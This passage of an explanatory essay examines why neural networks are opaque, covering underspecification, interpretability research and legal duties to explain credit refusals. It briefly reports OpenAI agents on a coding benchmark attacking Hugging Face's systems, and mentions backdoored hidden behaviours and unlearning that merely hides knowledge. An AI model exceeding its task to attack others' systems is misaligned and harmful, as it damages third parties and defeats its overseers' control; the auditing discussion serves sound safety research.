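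Sarkar also points out that people can take in only a limited amount of information, so an explanation of a bigger model has to leave out more. Five numbers are enough to list all the points on Dana's scorecard, but in a five-number explanation of the network, each number would have to cover 400,000 weights. This comparison exaggerates the loss, since many weights may overlap in function, but the explanation still cannot grow along with the model.

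The training data can be just as hard to survey. Sarkar estimates that one person would need over 40 years to check the labels of ImageNet's 14 million pictures, spending 30 seconds on each and working eight hours a day. A thousand people would need nearly four years to read the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. ImageNet contained racist and other abusive labels for photographs of real people, and thousands of researchers built models with it before anyone examined the labels closely. Developers who say they know their training data may therefore know its sources and how they filtered it, but not everything it contains.

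A complete record of a model's actions can also be too long to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to solve a coding benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the outside investigators had so much evidence that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

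### Underspecification

Someone who knows the code, the data and the test score still does not know which model training will produce. A network's weights usually start as random numbers, and the training examples arrive in a random order. Both depend on a number called the seed. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, classifies the seed as an arbitrary choice. Developers make other choices on purpose, such as using a simple model for readability, or by convention, such as copying popular settings. But they have no reason to prefer seed 7 to seed 8 before training and comparing the two models.

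D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 image networks with the same code and data, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

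If the scores follow a bell curve, two of these networks would typically differ by about 12 correct answers on 10,000 ordinary images and about 270 on 10,000 pixelated ones. A developer who expected the network to handle pixelated images could not have picked the better one from the code or the score on ordinary images. The team also trained models to predict kidney injury from patient records. Changing details such as the time of day in those records flipped different decisions in models that differed only in their random seed.

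Two equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals. If each is wrong about 10 percent of applicants, they may disagree about anywhere from none to 20 percent of them. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that a person refused by one model may reasonably question the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

Two models can agree on every case in the data for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a 2020 study in which two credit models made identical predictions, although gender influenced one of them and the other relied on facts such as income and tax history. To discover this difference, a lender would have had to examine the models themselves or try them on other records.

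But *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that disagreement between good models can be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests. It finds that the number of good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, since many distinct models may give nearly everyone the same prediction.

The seed may also matter less as language models grow. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs. Together with five existing runs, these let researchers compare ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how differently models with different seeds predict the next word. The models quickly became more alike early in training,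 then moved apart. The larger models later slowly became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. These results are encouraging for large models, but the study measured average agreement, and developers often worry most about unusual cases.

Developers can narrow the range of possible models by adding requirements to training. D'Amour and colleagues recommend this along with stress tests. For example, Dana's lender could require that the predicted risk never rises as the external estimate rises. That would exclude some bad models, but someone has to think of the requirement first.

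### Learning opacity

Developers may also fail to understand how training arrived at the weights. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this learning opacity, and distinguish it from not knowing which patterns the finished model relies on. The basic rule of training is short:

new weight = old weight − ε × slope

A weight's slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased, and ε is a small number called the learning rate. If a weight is 0.500, its slope is 2 and ε is 0.01, the new weight is 0.500 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.480. Training applies this rule to every weight and repeats it many times.

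Each slope depends on the current values of the other weights, so changing one weight alters the slopes for others, which alters their next steps, which in turn affects the first weight. Stein and Raidl call this feedback, and think it may be one reason researchers have no manageable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop. Researchers instead run experiments and generalize from the results, with the usual risks of biased designs and findings that others cannot reproduce.

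Even a one-line rule can be hard to predict without running it. In an example from population biology, each new value of x is 4x(1 − x). The tenth new value is 0.530 if x starts at 0.51 and 0.996 if it starts at 0.52.

Networks can also be sensitive to their initial weights, although Stein and Raidl think the range from which the software draws those weights matters more than their exact values. In one study they cite, a network learned its task with one range and failed with another. In a different study, the choice of range changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points.

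The training data can have similarly surprising effects. A network trained on simple shapes before more varied ones performed differently from one trained only on the varied shapes. In another experiment, an imperceptible change to a single training image flipped the model's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

Weather forecasters face a similar problem, but they can never measure the atmosphere exactly, whereas developers have an exact description of the process and can repeat it as often as they like. Even so, according to Stein and Raidl, developers often cannot foresee, even roughly, what a choice will do before they try it. Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be impossible to remove, because removing these sensitivities would fundamentally change how networks learn.

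Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers who altered the training image designed the change to flip predictions, so an accidental change of that size would normally do much less. The studies of starting ranges led to formulas for choosing a good range, which programmers now use routinely. Experiments can therefore make a surprising effect manageable without a full theory. However, Beisbart reports that computer scientists still struggle to explain why some models do so well on new data.

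Despite learning opacity, some finished models are readable, as the mammogram scorecards show. A large network, however, is hard to explain from either its weights or its training history.

### Questions that take too long to answer

A developer who cannot read a network could still use a computer to answer specific questions about it. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) examined how difficult this is for models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no.

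| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs to change to reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these facts settle the decision, whatever the other inputs are? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to a yes? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

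"Easy" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means that, under assumptions nearly all computer scientists accept, no method can guarantee such a limit for every model. The "harder still" question would remain hard even for a computer that could instantly answer questions like the version for trees.

Dana's scorecard shows why the first question is easy for a linear model. She has 8 points, and the lender accepts people with 5 or fewer. The program starts by removing the line that adds the most points to her score. That line adds at least 3 points, so the answer is one change. This method works because the points for each line don't depend on the other lines.

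In a network, the effect of one input can depend on others, as with the two drugs that cancel each other out. The program may therefore have to try many combinations. With 23 yes-or-no inputs there are about 8.4 million possible records, which a computer can check quickly. With 100 inputs there are about 10^30, and checking them at a billion a second would take roughly 40 trillion years.

These results describe the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, and many practical questions are narrower. A program can check whether changing at most three of 100 inputs would reverse a decision by trying only 166,750 combinations. It can also often find a small change that reverses the decision without proving that it is the smallest. Finding such a change might satisfy Dana, but it might not satisfy a regulator who wanted proof that a certain fact could never affect a decision.

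Neither trees nor linear models are easier on every question in the table. Finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is hard even for a decision tree, and counting is hard for a linear model. Counting is easy if the linear model's weights are small whole numbers, as on a scorecard. A program can always get a close approximation of the count for a linear model, but even approximate counting is hard for networks. The researchers also found that, under a further assumption, the smallest-change question is harder for limited-precision networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

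Combining trees can remove the advantage of a single tree, because a change that lowers the risk in one tree may raise it in another. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to ensembles such as Dana's. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability, since people can find an answer confusing even when a computer produces it easily.

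Cryptographic theory also shows that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains some kinds of model can hide behaviour in them that no practical inspection of the weights would reveal.

### What leading developers have said

The companies that build the largest models describe their own knowledge in similar terms. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the company designs the rules of training but not the specific behaviour that emerges, and no human can easily decipher the resulting connections. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on his website in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He thought people outside the field were right to be concerned, but that because of recent advances, researchers might understand models before the models became overwhelmingly powerful.

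Developers were still saying such things in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. VandeHei and Allen quote Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods. He wrote that checking whether models pursue the goals their developers intended was getting "really hard", and that new techniques were needed, such as ones that examine a model's inner workings. Every leading laboratory now has a team that tries to find out what its own AI is doing.

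Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that same week that "no one fully understands the consequences" of increasingly capable AI. That is an admission about AI's effects, not about how models work. A company could understand every step inside a model and still be unsure how it would affect jobs or security, just as a chemist may understand a drug without knowing how people will misuse it.

The companies have mixed reasons for making these statements, which are not measurements. Admitting ignorance may worry customers and regulators, but it can also make a product sound powerful or help excuse a failure. The statements are credible mainly because they agree with what independent researchers say about much smaller networks.

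### What developers do know

Amodei's sentence is too strong if read literally. The developers of a language model know its architecture, meaning how its layers connect and what arithmetic each one performs. They know that it outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text, and that the first stage of training penalized it for giving a low probability to the text that came next. They also know the main sources of data and the rule that adjusted the weights, and they have measured the model's behaviour on many tasks. Lillicrap and Kording think this kind of knowledge is more useful than a copy of the weights to someone who wants to build a different system.

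Such knowledge can support firm conclusions about a single decision. If the lender's network has no input for the weather, the weather on the day Dana applied cannot have changed her score. If sex is not an input, the network cannot use it directly, though it may use other facts correlated with it. If the developers required the predicted risk never to rise with the external estimate, they know without reading any weights that a higher estimate would not raise Dana's predicted risk if her other facts stayed the same.

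Developers can draw only limited conclusions from test results. If the network handled 10,000 test applicants well, it will probably handle most similar applicants well, but the developers may still not know why it refused Dana or what it would do with an unusual combination of facts. They can investigate either question with more tests, and they have begun to identify what some neurons and circuits do. Their understanding is partial, and it helps more with some questions than with others.

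Models built from readable parts, such as Caruana's hospital readmission model with its 4,456 terms, may also become too large for anyone to understand. The same is true of ordinary software. Suppose the lender has relied for thirty years on 20,000 handwritten rules, added by employees who have mostly left. No current employee understands the whole system, and a new rule might have unexpected effects.

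Still, an employee could find the six rules out of 20,000 that applied to Dana, read them, and perhaps discover who wrote them and why. In the neural network, hundreds of thousands of weights may contribute to her score, and none comes with a name or a reason.

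## How far trained networks can be reverse-engineered

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks by working out what their parts do and why. If they can do this for large networks, opacity is a gap in knowledge that research can close. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces such efforts back to the 1980s. By 2016, researchers had found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or negation in networks that process text.

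### Taking a network apart

A language model splits text into tokens, which can be words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds to these lists in two steps. First, the attention step copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then a set of neurons, units like those in the lender's network, processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the last token's list sets the probabilities for the next token.

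A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out an identifiable step. One of the simplest examples closes quotation marks in Python code, where text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, worked out how a small language model does this.

Researchers looked for units with a clear meaning and found two neurons in the first layer. One is active on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The researchers then traced both signals to a later layer, where the attention step uses the first to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position. There, the copied signal favours the matching mark. The whole circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

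This account could still be wrong, because a neuron can be active on quotation marks without affecting the answer. So researchers intervene on the network and check whether its output changes as they predicted. Gao and colleagues froze every part outside the circuit at its average value, and the circuit still did the task almost perfectly. Across their tasks, freezing only the circuits' few parts severely harmed performance.

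But they had trained this network specifically to be easy to take apart.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In ordinary networks, many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. After training, the pair of activations (1, 0) could represent money, (−0.5, 0.87) music and (−0.5, −0.87) weather. To detect a concept, a later layer multiplies the current activations by that concept's pair, adds the two products and ignores any negative total. If a text is about money alone, the totals are 1 for money and −0.5 for each of the others, so the layer detects only money. If the text is about both money and music, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the total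 for each of those concepts is 0.5, half what it would be if the concept appeared alone. The scheme therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. But because the first neuron helps represent all three concepts, nobody could tell which concept is present by watching that neuron alone.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns the activations x into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. A common version of the training loss is

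‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + ... + fm)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and no feature can be negative. The first term penalizes bad copies, and the second penalizes using many features at once. In the example, a good autoencoder would have one feature each for money, music and weather. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and give it a name.

By mid-2024, researchers had used autoencoders to identify features in models with billions of weights. Barez and colleagues list problems with the method, including features that never become active, duplicates, and features that change with the random seed used to train the autoencoder. The autoencoder also copies the network's internal activity imperfectly, so the list of features leaves out part of what the network computes.

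### Circuit tracing

To explain a model's answer, researchers also have to find out how its features affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for doing this. The researchers replace the model's neurons with a more readable component trained to imitate them. They then draw a graph of the features active on a single prompt, with an arrow for each contribution one feature made to another.

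Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph of the model's computation ran from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, as expected if the graph was correct. But they judged that the method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs covered a small part of what the model was doing.

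Gao and colleagues add that the method does not fully explain why the attention step picks the tokens it does. The general connections between features are also so noisy that researchers have to trace each prompt separately, so each graph explains only one answer. Rudin's objection to approximations also applies, because the graph describes a stand-in for the model. Testing the graph on the original model, as in the Dallas example, partly answers that objection.

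### Claims that single neurons are readable

Researchers would not need a stand-in if they could read the neurons themselves. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable. Cammarata examined neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. About 90 percent of the halves had one main job, 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in the model it studied, even by its most generous measure.

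Cammarata thinks many apparently unrelated jobs have a shared origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The 90 percent figure comes from a preliminary audit and depends on how weak an activation must be for the researcher to ignore it, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second language model could distinguish random text from passages on which a neuron fired with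 95 percent accuracy.

That test is easier than it may seem, because a vague description such as "places in the American West" would separate text about Colorado from most random text. The judge's accuracy is also less useful when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time whether or not it fires. The judge will catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 4,995 others, so the neuron will have fired in only about 2 percent of the flagged passages. A stricter test used the descriptions to simulate how strongly each neuron fires, token by token. Using the simulated values repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

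In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the name John both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Someone who read only the texts that activate it would see two unrelated topics, but its contribution is the same in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact.

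Even if people can understand each neuron in a model, they cannot understand the model if it uses too many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss to at most 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Reading descriptions of those 286,000 neurons, at ten seconds each, would take one person about 20 forty-hour weeks for a single token. These results do not refute the 90 percent claim, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested.

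The two sides may also be right about different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the lists of numbers that pass between layers, where saving space matters more, but not in the neurons. Other evidence suggests that researchers can trace circuits through neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do. They also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies using the neurons of Llama 3.1 and got similar results.

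### Training networks to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed how the network is trained instead of trying to analyze a finished one. After each training step, the software sets all but the largest weights to zero. It gradually keeps fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 is left. A neuron that could take input from 2,000 numbers would then take input from two on average, which makes it hard to spread a concept across many neurons.

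Researchers trained sparse models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit, or set of model parts, that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 percent. In ordinary, dense models with a similar overall loss on Python code, the smallest circuits were about 16 times as large.

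Fewer connections make a model less capable, but a larger model can recover some of that loss.

| Change to the model | Capability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Falls | Get smaller |
| More weights in total, same number nonzero | Rises | Get smaller |

Developers therefore face something like Breiman's dilemma when a model's size is fixed, but a bigger model can be both more capable and easier to read, because the same number of connections can go in more places, with fewer at each neuron. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same capability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a readable frontier model.

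In one study, the researchers' best evidence that they understood a circuit concerns lists in Python, which open and close with square brackets. A list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The circuit marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and predicts a double closing bracket if the average is high enough. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the circuit should wrongly predict a single closing bracket.

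The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar capability. The researchers could also make it fail by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list. They had predicted these failures from the circuit, much as a reader of the apartment formula could predict that three bathrooms would inflate the price.

Still, the researchers chose three circuits to study by hand because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day. The parts of the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and further parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

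To learn about models that already exist, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to transfer the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. The researchers call this work preliminary, but it could let developers study one important behaviour, such as deception, without understanding the whole model.

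### Reading individual weights

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore looked across all kinds of text and tried to describe when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for recognizing them, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

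To test a rule, they remove the weight, then restore it only where the rule applies. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350. If restoring it where the rule applies brings the loss back to 2.341, that recovers 90 percent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss only to 2.349, that recovers 10 percent. A weight passes if restoring it where the rule applies recovers at least 75 percent of the effect, restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25 percent, and the rule applies to no more than half the tokens. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed reliably on ten fresh samples of text.

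| Model | Weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model of varied text | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but about 85 percent of the nonzero weights still failed in the best case. Some of them may have a clear role that a short rule about nearby tokens cannot express. The rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A rule that passes shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

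### Inside tabular foundation models

Lenders and hospitals are more likely to use the tabular foundation models that now lead the accuracy rankings. These stack 12 to 24 layers, or blocks, on top of the part that first encodes the table. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested how much of that depth eight such models need on 171 classification data sets. They replaced a run of consecutive blocks with a single linear map:

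output ≈ input × W + b

Here the input is the list of numbers that enters the first replaced block, and the output is the list the last one would have produced. The software fits W and b in one step, without using the outcomes of the cases it fits them on. Replacing half the blocks lowered the AUC by a median of at most 0.002 in every model. With one block left, TabPFN-3, an earlier relative of TabPFN-3.5, had an AUC within a median of 0.007 of the full model's.

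Most models collapsed when the researchers removed the same blocks without adding the map, so the replaced blocks had been contributing to the output. Some problems also need the network's depth. When only one block was left, the largest average loss was 0.128, on a data set whose outcome follows a logical rule over the inputs. Predicting quantities needed more blocks than sorting cases into categories.

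This leaves much less of the network to reverse-engineer, but it does not make the rest readable, because the map is linear in the network's internal numbers, which have no plain meaning, rather than in the 23 facts in Dana's file. In TabPFN-3, the most important computation seems to happen in the encoders, before the blocks.

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, gave TabPFN v2 tables in which the outcome was a × b + c. They then trained probes, which are simple models that try to predict a chosen quantity from the network's activations (its internal numbers). The probes could recover a × b in the middle layers and the final answer by layer 5, but the network's own output step could not produce the answer from the activations until around layer 8. This suggests that the network computes the product before the sum and finishes easy problems early, which fits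 the finding that it has more layers than it needs.

But the researchers did not intervene, so they showed that the product is present, not that the network uses it. Probes for the weights in a simple linear formula also failed when the researchers pooled activations from separate tables, apparently because the network stores the weights differently for each table. A probe that one lender built for its own records might therefore fail on another's. The tasks were also noiseless sums, which are much simpler than predicting who will default.

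### Several explanations for one behaviour

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field's problems with a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Similarly, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

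More than one circuit in a trained network may explain the same behaviour. Suppose a network contains two copies of the quotation circuit, and either copy alone can give the right answer. A program that searches for the smallest working circuit will return only one copy, and it could be either. A developer who then switched off that copy, expecting to change the behaviour, would see no effect.

Gao and colleagues have good evidence that their own circuits lack complete spare copies, because disabling the circuits did severe damage. A subtler problem is that their search rewards any set of parts that gets the right answers, so it might find a method that the full network hardly uses. They accept that freezing parts at their average values is an imperfect test of this. The bracket circuit is more convincing because it predicted mistakes that the full model made on new kinds of input, which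 an invented explanation would be unlikely to do.

The objection about partial coverage is harder to answer. Defenders can say that a partial account is useful and that the methods are improving quickly, as the neuron results suggest. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect concepts that a model is ready to put into words, some of which never appear in its answer. But the paper describes these concepts as sitting on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. Gao and colleagues themselves concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that ordinary testing misses, and they warn that partial understanding may create false confidence.

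### What a developer could certify today

Suppose Dana's lender uses a language model to read applicants' letters, and a regulator asks whether the model treats women worse. The developers might find a neuron that is active when a letter mentions a husband. If switching it off reverses 40 refusals among 1,000 letters, they can show that the neuron affects decisions on those letters, and by how much. Anyone with the weights and the letters can repeat the test.

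Developers could certify more about a small weight-sparse network doing a narrow task. They could list a handful of parts and show that these are enough for the task and that the network does badly without them. The result would hold for the kind of input they tested, but a different input can break it, as the bracket circuit shows.

No current method would let the lender certify that an applicant's sex has no effect. If 3 percent of the neurons in a million-neuron model remain unexplained, any of those 30,000 might carry information about sex. Combinations of neurons that look harmless individually might also carry it.

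These tools are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours added to models by extra training. Neurons also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. To answer the regulator, the lender would still have to compare decisions on letters that differ only in the applicant's sex, as it would with any black box.

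## Who answers for decisions that no one can fully explain

Dana's lender may have to account for refusing her even if nobody there can follow the 500 trees. Dana wants a reason, so that she can correct a mistake or do better next time. A regulator wants evidence that the model works and treats people fairly. A court hearing a claim for damages has to decide whether the lender owes somebody money.

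The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. A model cannot take part in such a relationship, but the people who built it, bought it or acted on its output can. Even if they cannot explain the model, they can explain much of what they did, such as how they chose the training data, the outcome to predict, the tests and the cut-off for refusing a loan.

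### What an applicant can demand

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it replied that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing.

The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to explain to someone in her position "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be clear enough for her to understand which facts the company used, even if the calculation is complex. Sending her the algorithm or a description of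 every step would not be enough, because she could not easily understand either. The judges suggested that the company might satisfy the law by telling her how far different facts would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

Dana's lender could probably meet this standard without understanding its ensemble. It could list the facts it used, rerun the model on altered records and tell her that an external estimate of 72 would have been enough. But the explanation has to accurately describe the model that refused her. The Austrian customer had already received an explanation that did not fit the result.

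She also needs a way to check what the company tells her. An expert advising the court in Vienna wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The agency objected that its method was a trade secret. The EU court ruled that a company cannot automatically refuse for that reason. It must show the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

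The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence and makes her own decision, the right may not apply.

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation for decisions in which a human takes part. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask the organization that used the AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, if the decision seriously affects the person asking and no other EU law already gives them the same right.

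It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Going by the dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, it has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. BEUC, a European consumer group, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article's phrase "main elements" is vague enough that a lender might offer much less.

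US law requires less detail. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal, at least if she asks. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. But the lender does not have to say how each factor counted against her. Dana might learn that the reasons were her external estimate and her number of accounts, without learning that 72 or 16 would have been enough.

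Even a lender with a readable scorecard has some choice about which reasons to give. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one method of choosing them, including comparing the applicant's points with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed.

| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
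| Recent inquiries | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Late payments | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Compared with all applicants, a rejected loan applicant is 4 points worse on credit inquiries and 2 points worse on late payments, so inquiries come first in the lender's list of reasons. Compared with applicants who just passed, she is 1 point worse on inquiries and 3 points worse on late payments, so late payments come first. Both lists are accurate. If the model is complex, the lender may also not know how many points she lost on each factor.

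The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) stated in a circular that lenders owe specific reasons for their decisions even when they rely on complex algorithms. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the circular made no exception for lenders that could not identify the reasons for their models' decisions. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample form that did not accurately describe the decision.

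The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. It probably withdrew the 2023 circular too, since WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a law firm's bulletin, mentions several withdrawn items on notices for AI-based refusals. Russell Vought, then running the bureau, wrote that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final", according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*.

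The circulars only interpreted the statute and the regulation, so withdrawing them changed neither. Lenders still owe applicants specific reasons, and Regulation B contains no exemption for complex models. It is now less certain how strictly the bureau will enforce the duty.

### What an overseer can check

People who distrust an automated decision often ask to see the source code. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argued that disclosing it is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. People who read the code may be unable to tell what the program will do, or whether the organization ran that version. Disclosure can also expose private data or help tax cheats avoid detection.

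Kroll and colleagues propose that organizations use cryptography to prove that they followed their own rules. Before taking any applications, Dana's lender would attach a long random number to its model file and run the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Publishing the code would commit the lender to one model without revealing it, because changing even one weight would produce a different code, and nobody can practically work back from the code to the model.

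When the lender refuses Dana, it includes a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets her check that the committed model gives 62 percent for her record without revealing anything else about the model. In a simple kind of proof, Dana sets random challenges, and a lender that had secretly used another model would fail each one half the time. Its chance of passing 20 challenges would be (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

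A lender can prove that it applied the rule it had committed to even if nobody understands the model. The rule could still be a bad one, such as refusing everyone called Dana. The lender can also prove that the model has properties someone defined precisely in advance, such as not taking sex as an input.

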